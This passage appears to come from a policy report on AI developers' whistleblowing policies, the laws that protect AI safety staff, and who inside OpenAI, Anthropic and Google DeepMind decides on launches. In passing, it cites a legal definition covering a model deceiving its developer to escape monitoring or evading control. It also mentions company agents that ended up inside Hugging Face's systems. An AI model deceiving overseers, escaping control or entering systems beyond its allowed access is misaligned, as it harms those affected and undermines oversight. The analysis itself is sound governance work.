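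AIWI still found no way to appeal an outcome and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with it. It couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the lawyers, HR and the executives. It also pointed out that the policy omits some duties that California law imposes, such as monthly updates. AIWI calls its assessment preliminary. It reviewed only the document, and OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. The assessment looks too generous on one point, because AIWI welcomes the new deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI set them only for misconduct.

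### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a reporting policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), policies that Anthropic had not made public cover other concerns, including ordinary violations of the law.

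Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if the complaint is about that officer. The officer understands the subject, so the tester wouldn't need to explain why her filter matters. But he has a personal interest in the answer, because a breach of the RSP may reflect badly on his own work.

Anyone who wants to remain anonymous can report through a website run by NAVEX, an outside company, and gets a password for logging in later to add information and answer questions. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks research partners and outside evaluators can use the channel too. Anthropic prohibits retaliation and treats internal reports about the RSP as legally protected, but AIWI could not establish the legal basis for treating them as protected.

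Anthropic has updated its reporting policy since AIWI described it. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a web page that logs changes, records an update that Anthropic shared with staff in February and published on 24 March 2026. The update added reporting channels, brought the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP, and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could matter because people often don't know whether what they have seen breaks a rule, and asking about it is a smaller step than making an accusation. Anthropic has since revised the RSP itself, most recently on 26 May, but the log shows no later change to the reporting policy.

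Because the channel is tied to the RSP, Anthropic also narrows what staff can report as a breach when it loosens a commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, criticises version 3.0 of the RSP for weakening Anthropic's pledge to pause development. An employee who saw the company continue when the old text required a pause might therefore have nothing to report under this policy. Similarly, the tester can't easily show that 70% is a breach unless the RSP makes clear how good a filter has to be. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broader, since it includes inadequate safeguards whether or not they violate anything.

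### What the other developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about the remaining companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) and the previous edition. For each edition, the institute collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire.

In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, Google DeepMind said it had a public whistleblowing policy, then explained that the public part was Google's code of conduct and that several internal policies covered the rest. The institute did not accept this as a public policy.

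By the institute's reading, Google has a code with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but keeps the policies themselves private. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute could not find a public copy.

xAI confirmed that it has a policy and keeps it private. Its answers suggest that the policy covers only violations of laws and regulations, with reports going to a manager, HR or the legal team. The tester's filter would probably fall outside it, because a weak safeguard need not break any law. xAI has also stated that employees are protected if they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

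The table combines the published policies with the survey answers and adds the institute's scores for policy quality, which run from 0 to 10.

| Developer | What is public | Safety concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Deadlines for a reply | Score, late 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes, on a separate track | Yes | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct | 4.8 | 5.4 |
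| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches | Breaches of the RSP | Yes | None found | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy, link to a hotline | Yes, judging by the institute's scores | Unclear | None found | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Only breaches of law, by its own account | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified | None, by its own account | 1.0 | 1.0 |
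| Mistral | Statement that a policy exists | Not disclosed | Yes, by its own account | Not disclosed | Not rated | 0.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | Breaches of law or company rules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

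The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI are based mostly on what the companies told the institute in 2025, and outsiders cannot check them against the policies.

### What the ratings measure

Since July 2025, AIWI has pressed companies to publish their policies, with the support of more than 35 signatories. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

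AIWI's *AI Companies* describes the campaign's three levels of disclosure. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than the existence of a policy and an address for complaints. Level 1 requires a public policy with enough detail for outsiders to judge it, including who can report, who investigates and how long a reply takes. At Level 2, a company also publishes results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people who reported have since left. In December 2025, AIWI placed OpenAI and Anthropic at Level 1. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral remained at Level 0, and no company had reached Level 2.

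AIWI stresses that these levels measure only transparency, so a company could move up to Level 1 by publishing a poor policy, or stay at Level 0 while running an excellent system in private.

The institute also tries to measure quality by scoring each policy on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions specific to AI. The points fall under five headings: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. But the institute gives a zero wherever it has no information, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad policy.

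Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions. The company did not answer the whistleblowing questions in 2025 but did in 2026. It may have improved its policy in between, but telling the institute more about an unchanged policy could also have raised the score.

Some individual scores also seem inconsistent with the documents. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It gives OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one. OpenAI had told the institute in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee, but the 2026 policy doesn't list the board as a place to report. Google's four scores for AI safety are all 10, but the institute prints their average as 9.

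This matters mainly because the leading companies' scores are close. The overall score is the average of the five headings, so changing OpenAI's 0 to a 10 raises its total from 5.4 to 5.6. Using Google's individual scores as printed raises its total to 5.8, which would put it ahead of Anthropic. Such corrections wouldn't close the gap between these three companies and xAI, but they could change the order of the three, so that order isn't worth arguing about.

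AIWI cites a less favorable evaluation of Google, which ranked its whistleblowing system among the bottom three of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands. That evaluation covered many industries and may have used different criteria, so it doesn't refute the institute's score. Still, a company that keeps its policies private and describes them in a questionnaire can present them at their best.

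The institute gave its lowest scores for checking whether a system works. Every company got 0 for measuring effectiveness and for independent certification, and only Meta got any points under that heading, for training its staff. By comparison, 54% of the companies in a 2024 Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing cases, according to AIWI. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews, and once, during a review with METR, it shared some information about use of its channel. If it published figures regularly, it would be the first AI company to reach Level 2.

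The institute also asks a panel of experts to grade each company's governance as a whole, including its past treatment of people who spoke up as well as its written policy. In July 2026 the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel had little direct evidence on whether staff trust the channels.

### Evidence from other industries

There are no results from AI developers, so the best evidence that internal channels help comes from a 2020 study by Stubben and Welch of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less in them.

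An executive who sees complaints rise might fear the opposite. A plausible explanation is that employees report problems early and managers fix them before a regulator or a court gets involved. If so, a developer whose hotline received no reports last year should be worried.

However, the study is observational, so it can't show that the reports caused the difference. Well-run companies may both encourage people to speak up and break fewer laws. The study also doesn't show that collecting more complaints would help a company that ignores them. The outcomes it measures, fines and lawsuits, usually follow alleged violations. That makes it much more relevant to OpenAI's misconduct track than to the safety track, where the tester and the launch team may disagree about a risk without anyone having broken a rule.

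AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. EQS sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in that result, and the figures leave out any damage the companies never discovered.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people whose information helps it enforce securities law. In its 2021 report to Congress, the SEC found that three quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. Campaigners use this figure to argue that internal channels matter because most people try them first.

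The share of people reaching the SEC who first reported internally can't show whether internal channels work, because people whose employers fixed the problem had little reason to go to the SEC. For example, suppose 900 employees at one company report internally. The company resolves 840 of the cases, and the other 60 employees go to the SEC, along with 20 who never reported internally. At a second company, 60 employees report internally, the company ignores them all, and they go to the SEC along with 20 who never reported internally. In both cases, 75% of the people who reach the SEC reported internally first, even though the first company resolved 93% of its internal reports and the second resolved none.

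AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who first reported internally. A high share is to be expected, because employers can only retaliate against people they know have reported, and they usually find out through internal reports. Estimating the danger of reporting also requires knowing how many people reported internally and faced no retaliation. AI developers could supply that number for their own channels, but none has published it.

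## What the law requires and whom it protects

The law sets a minimum for developers' own reporting policies. In the United States, the most specific rules come from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Most of the Act covers what developers must publish and what they must report to the state, but it also adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code that protects some of the people who work for them.

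### SB 53's protection for safety staff

The chapter applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. No frontier developer may retaliate against protected staff, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting process.

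SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains servers and happens to open a strange log probably doesn't. It isn't clear whether her coverage would depend on her job description or her actual work. Among the OpenAI staff who dealt with the agents' message board in summer 2026, the security responders would have a better claim to protection than the people who repaired the software store.

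An earlier draft of the bill covered contractors. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late changes removed them and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, was also critical, but credited the Act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

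A covered employee's disclosure must concern one of two things. It can concern a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules, or a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The Act sets a high bar for catastrophe: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

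- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as damage. The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief about the danger, but she doesn't have to be right.

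The law's standard of a "specific and substantial danger" is poorly suited to early warning. In the earlier example, each of the three teams saw a 9% chance of danger. That was well worth mentioning to colleagues, but a court might not agree that it meets the standard. The law protects staff most when the evidence is strong, and by then the warning may no longer be early.

Protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A compliance officer with no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify. California's Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list either, although the Act requires it to accept incident reports from the public. A cautious employee would copy in her manager or use the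 attorney general's hotline. Her report to the attorney general is exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

#### The anonymous process

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. That standard is easier to meet than reasonable cause, so the anonymous process suits an uncertain warning better than the rest of the chapter does. But if colleagues guess who sent the warning, she may have to show reasonable cause to win a retaliation case.

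The company must update the employee who made the disclosure every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These duties go further than OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadlines for safety concerns.

Still, a monthly update is slow for the tester whose model launches in ten days, and the directors might not read about her filter for three months. The Act doesn't require the company to delay the launch, finish the investigation by a given date or explain why it disagrees with her.

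#### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose a company dismisses a researcher three weeks after her report and blames a poor performance review. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her considerably, since the company holds most of the records.

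She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, who may stay silent for fear of the same treatment. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't itself provide for back pay or damages, though an employee can combine its remedies with those in other laws. The law's fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency rules, such as failing to report an incident, but not to retaliation.

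### What section 1102.5 adds, and what neither law covers

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is older and much broader. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), it protects employees in any job who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to any employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation, such as a compliance officer. The law firm Shouse Law puts the fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation.

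SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful at AI developers by turning some broken promises into violations of law. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and avoid making materially misleading statements about those risks. So if a company skips a test that its framework requires, any employee, including an engineer who maintains the servers, can report a breach of state law. But a vaguely worded framework is harder to breach.

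The two laws together still leave several kinds of warning unprotected.

SB 53 doesn't protect an employee without safety duties who reports a catastrophic danger, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect her if nobody has broken the law. California also protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, according to a staff notice from CSUDH, a state university, but that protection covers dangers to employees, not to the public.

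A safety researcher may worry about a harm that is serious but not catastrophic in the Act's sense. If a chatbot encouraged 60 vulnerable people to hurt themselves in 60 separate conversations, those injuries would probably not arise from a single incident. The researcher would be protected only if the company was breaking some law.

An employee may also be unprotected because she tells the wrong person. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had worked out on 17 July that the company's own agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and had phoned a friend there to warn him. Neither law lists victims of an attack or journalists as protected recipients.

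Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, according to a summary by Tofigh Law. Federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher worried about a danger that breaks no law can't rely on that immunity, so SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected disclosures matters more to her.

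### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before then, someone reporting a problem with an AI model had to connect it to an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data.

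The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, the self-employed, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and within the directive's scope. They may report to an authority without telling their employer first. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

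EU whistleblower law requires a breach, but this is less of an obstacle than in California. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. A researcher who thinks a safeguard is far too weak can argue that the company has failed in this duty. Her argument is weaker if the company studied the risk carefully and disagreed with her, and no court has yet decided when such a disagreement involves a breach.

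In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can write anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through the tool. The directive didn't cover the AI Act until more than eight months after the tool opened, so people who reported breaches of the Act before then couldn't be sure of protection from their employers.

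The directive protects people who go to the press or the public only in narrow circumstances. Usually they must first have reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and seen no appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company, but not just because they think the authority is slow.

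National laws put the directive into practice, so details vary between countries. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest, even if no law has been broken. Protection still depends on who receives the disclosure, and the conditions are stricter for public disclosure.

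### The federal whistleblower bill

No US federal law specifically protects AI safety warnings. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed an open letter in 2024. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is meant to fix this. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, and it went to the committee responsible for labour. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress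 Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report violations of federal law related to AI, security failures that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

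Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording about an appropriate response. A whistleblower would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company's response to it was inadequate. In the tester's case, the launch team planned to fix the Portuguese filter within a month. The company could call that plan an appropriate response, and the tester would have to prove otherwise before a court considered how the company had treated her. This seems to me the bill's most serious flaw, because many disputes about AI risk are about whether the response was good enough.

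The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no claim under the bill unless the same conduct broke a federal rule. People at outside evaluation firms might be unprotected as well, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues compare this gap to one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010.

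The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay with interest. A researcher on $400,000 who spent a year out of work could claim $800,000. But if she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, the bill wouldn't clearly restore them. It also doesn't explicitly stop an employer from threatening her visa. The bill contains no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be $50 million, or 5,000 times the maximum under section 1102.5.

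### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* mentions no protection for staff in its account of the Act's duties. Laguerre (2026) reported in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* that the state's attorney general had invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe conduct through a confidential portal. The portal doesn't create a new right against retaliation.

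New York workers have a good general whistleblower law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

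Illinois has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws but mentions no provisions for staff, so it is unclear whether SB 315 has any. Since January 2025, the general Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### Three reporters

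Consider three people with concerns about the same large developer in San Francisco.

The first is the tester, a safety researcher who thinks the weak Portuguese filter could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has followed its framework and broken no law, but SB 53 still protects her if she has reasonable cause to think the danger is specific, substantial and large enough. A report that gives only the 70% figure might fall short, so she should also explain how the missed requests could lead to mass casualties.

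The second is a freelance security specialist on a three-month contract. He discovers that the company skipped a test its framework requires, which breaches SB 53. He has better evidence of wrongdoing than the tester but much less protection. His best argument in California is that he is legally an employee. The state presumes that workers are employees unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business, but the rule has many exceptions for professionals and for dealings between businesses.

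The third employee left the safety team in the spring. In the autumn she tells the attorney general that the company's published account of its tests was misleading, and the company cancels her remaining shares. If she had reported before leaving and the company had dismissed her for it, SB 53 would clearly apply. But the Act defines a covered employee in the present tense and doesn't mention former staff, so it may not protect her. She could argue that the Act bans agreements that prevent disclosure, and that the company is enforcing one she signed while she was a covered employee. No court appears to have decided this.

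The table applies each law as if the person worked where it is in force.

| Reporter | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | New York's section 740 | EU directive | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who sees a catastrophic danger but no breach | Yes, with reasonable cause | No | Yes | Unsettled; depends on the AI Act's duty to mitigate risk | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
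| Contractor who sees a breach of the company's framework | No, unless legally an employee with safety duties | Unsettled; depends on employee status | Yes, if an individual contractor | Yes, if it also breaches EU law | Only if it also breaches federal law or involves a danger or security failure the bill covers |
| Former employee who reports a misleading safety statement | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes | Yes, if it also breaches EU law | Only if it also breaches federal law or involves a danger or security failure the bill covers |

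All of these answers assume that the person reports to a recipient the law recognises. SB 53 doesn't specify whether it covers someone who works remotely from Texas for the San Francisco company.

### Proposals to displace state law

Congress could also take away some of this protection. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set federal rules on catastrophic risk. As introduced, its section 9(b) would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

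Staff rights aren't on that list, but federal law could still weaken them. SB 53 protects disclosures on two grounds, one of which is a violation of its transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, that ground would cover little. The other ground, catastrophic danger, might survive as employment law. The anonymous process is harder to classify, because a company could describe monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors as a form of incident reporting.

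Section 1102.5 looks safer because, if PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarises the bill correctly, states could keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes, so Californian employees could use it to report breaches of the FRONTIER Act itself.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. SB 53's staff chapter would be more likely to survive under that version, but it is unclear how anyone would compare its stringency with a federal bill that may have no equivalent chapter.

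Some supporters of pre-emption also support whistleblower protections. Obernolte sponsors the House whistleblower bill, and Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsors the Senate one. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) also promotes her own draft, which would create "one rulebook for AI". If Congress passed pre-emption first, employees could lose state rights before they gained federal ones.

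The federal government can also influence state law without passing a law of its own. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter objected to the bill as a whole, so it doesn't show that the White House specifically opposed protecting staff.

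### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a lawsuit or an enforcement action under SB 53's staff provisions, or a retaliation case based on the EU directive's extension to the AI Act. Both sets of rules are new, and a dispute can end in settlement or arbitration without a public record.

Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the disclosures the office has reviewed from covered employees. The report won't count warnings that stayed inside a company, and the law doesn't require developers to publish those.

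## Who decides when a safety concern reaches the top

Suppose OpenAI's compliance team finds that the people launching the tester's model saw only a reassuring average for all languages, and passes her concern up nine days before launch. Several people above her could now hear about the Portuguese filter. Some can only give advice and others can stop the launch, and those with the most power usually have the least direct contact with the test results.

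### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The group can recommend going ahead, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework's original version, from December 2023, defined leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates. It also let leadership appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms. So the tester's case would go to experts who understand filters but are appointed by the executive they advise.

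OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding. If that documentation assumes the filter works about equally well in every major language, her 70% figure contradicts it. Pointing this out is a stronger argument than saying the launch team was too relaxed.

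OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's executives. The committee took its present form in September 2024, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair. All its members were directors, and chief executive Sam Altman, who had sat on an earlier version, left. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, she recorded that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the most important concession is a different one, that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions.

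So the committee has the formal power to stop the tester's launch for a reason that no framework mentions, but the directors would first have to know about the filter. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to show them important changes to the framework itself. It has no rule about when they must hear an employee's concern.

OpenAI may soon change some of this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds.

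### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced the May version on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The two officials then judge whether the assessment is adequate and approve any plans for development or release that depend on it.

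The officer's duties also include approving relevant decisions about individual models, which appears to amount to a veto. However, the policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints and can remove the officer. The veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer. The current text also doesn't specify whether Jared Kaplan still holds the post.

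Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after the two decision-makers have made it. They receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism, so they can at least see whether staff objected. The board also gets quarterly updates on reported violations of the policy, and prompt notice when staff substantiate one that involves a material safety risk.

The board and the Trust must both approve a report in advance if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Suppose Anthropic concludes that its new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, but that a rival already sells an equally helpful model. Releasing Anthropic's model might then add little risk. But every developer could make the same argument about the others, so it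 makes sense to require a vote from people who don't run the company. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer persuade themselves that the model is safe enough in absolute terms, the board and the Trust don't have to vote.

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They can elect and remove some of the directors, and when Anthropic announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment, it said the Trust's choices now make up a majority of the board. In principle the Trust could therefore change who runs the company, but that would be a slow way to settle an argument about a filter. The trustees' independence also has limits, because rules about shares don't address the prospect of a job at Anthropic. Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in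 January 2026 and later stepped down to join the company, though there is no sign that this prospect influenced him as a trustee.

Anthropic weakened some safeguards in 2026 and strengthened others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyses the February rewrite, which weakened the company's pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises delay mainly when it has a significant lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures, although it says it may pause in other cases. In April the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The others still get a lightly redacted version, but the redactions could hide a paragraph from the person best placed to raise a concern about it.

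### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has described two internal councils. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King have co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Co-founder Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable systems.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives these councils more than an advisory role. When tests show a model getting close to a dangerous capability, one or both councils, or a compliance council for the whole of Google, review and approve the plan for dealing with it. If the model reaches that capability, Google makes it generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't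 specify which body a worried researcher would need to convince.

| Body or post | Who sits on it, and who chooses them | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders, chosen by top management | Test results and evidence on safeguards | Advise |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors on the Foundation's board | Major releases and leadership's decisions | Delay or halt a release |
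| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One employee; the policy doesn't say who chooses | Risk Reports, criticism from staff, reports of broken rules | Approve or refuse, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board | Directors elected by stockholders and the Trust | Approved Risk Reports, quarterly updates on broken rules | Refuse approval when marginal risk is a major argument |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake, chosen by existing trustees | Approved Risk Reports and regular briefings | Refuse approval in the same cases; elect and remove directors |
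| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior staff | Safety cases and response plans | Approve or refuse |

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

A board can't easily check executives if it depends on them for its information. If the launch report gives only the 95% average, the directors may approve the tester's model without knowing there was anything to discuss.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers employ internal auditors who report to the board and are independent of senior management. The auditors would check whether test results reach decision makers intact, whether compliance staff close concerns for good reasons, and whether the reviews in the company's frameworks actually happen. They would not decide whether a given test result is good enough. Schuett also suggests that they could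 receive whistleblower reports, which would give staff a route to the board that bypasses the executives.

The proposal builds on the "three lines of defence" model, common in banking, which Schuett had already applied to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two do their jobs. At OpenAI, the launch team would manage the filter, while the safety staff, the compliance team and the Safety Advisory Group would challenge the launch team's choices. Writing down who does what can reveal risks that nobody is responsible for, such as the internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked properly.

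Banks' three lines of defence failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. The lines had blurred, and the staff who brought in revenue had far more status than those who checked them. In a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto added that the specialists often lacked independence and skills, and that auditors' assessments of risk could be inadequate.

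All of these problems could be worse at an AI developer. Few auditors can tell whether a test of a biological-weapons filter measures the right thing, and most people who can are probably already building such tests. Auditors also work on a schedule. They might discover in November that nobody acted on a good warning in March, which would help the next tester but not the one who raised the concern. Schuett thinks internal audit may not be sufficient, and argues only that companies shouldn't skip an obvious first step. That seems right, since internal audit is a good way to keep directors informed but does little to resolve a dispute that needs a decision within days.

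### Two models that OpenAI held back

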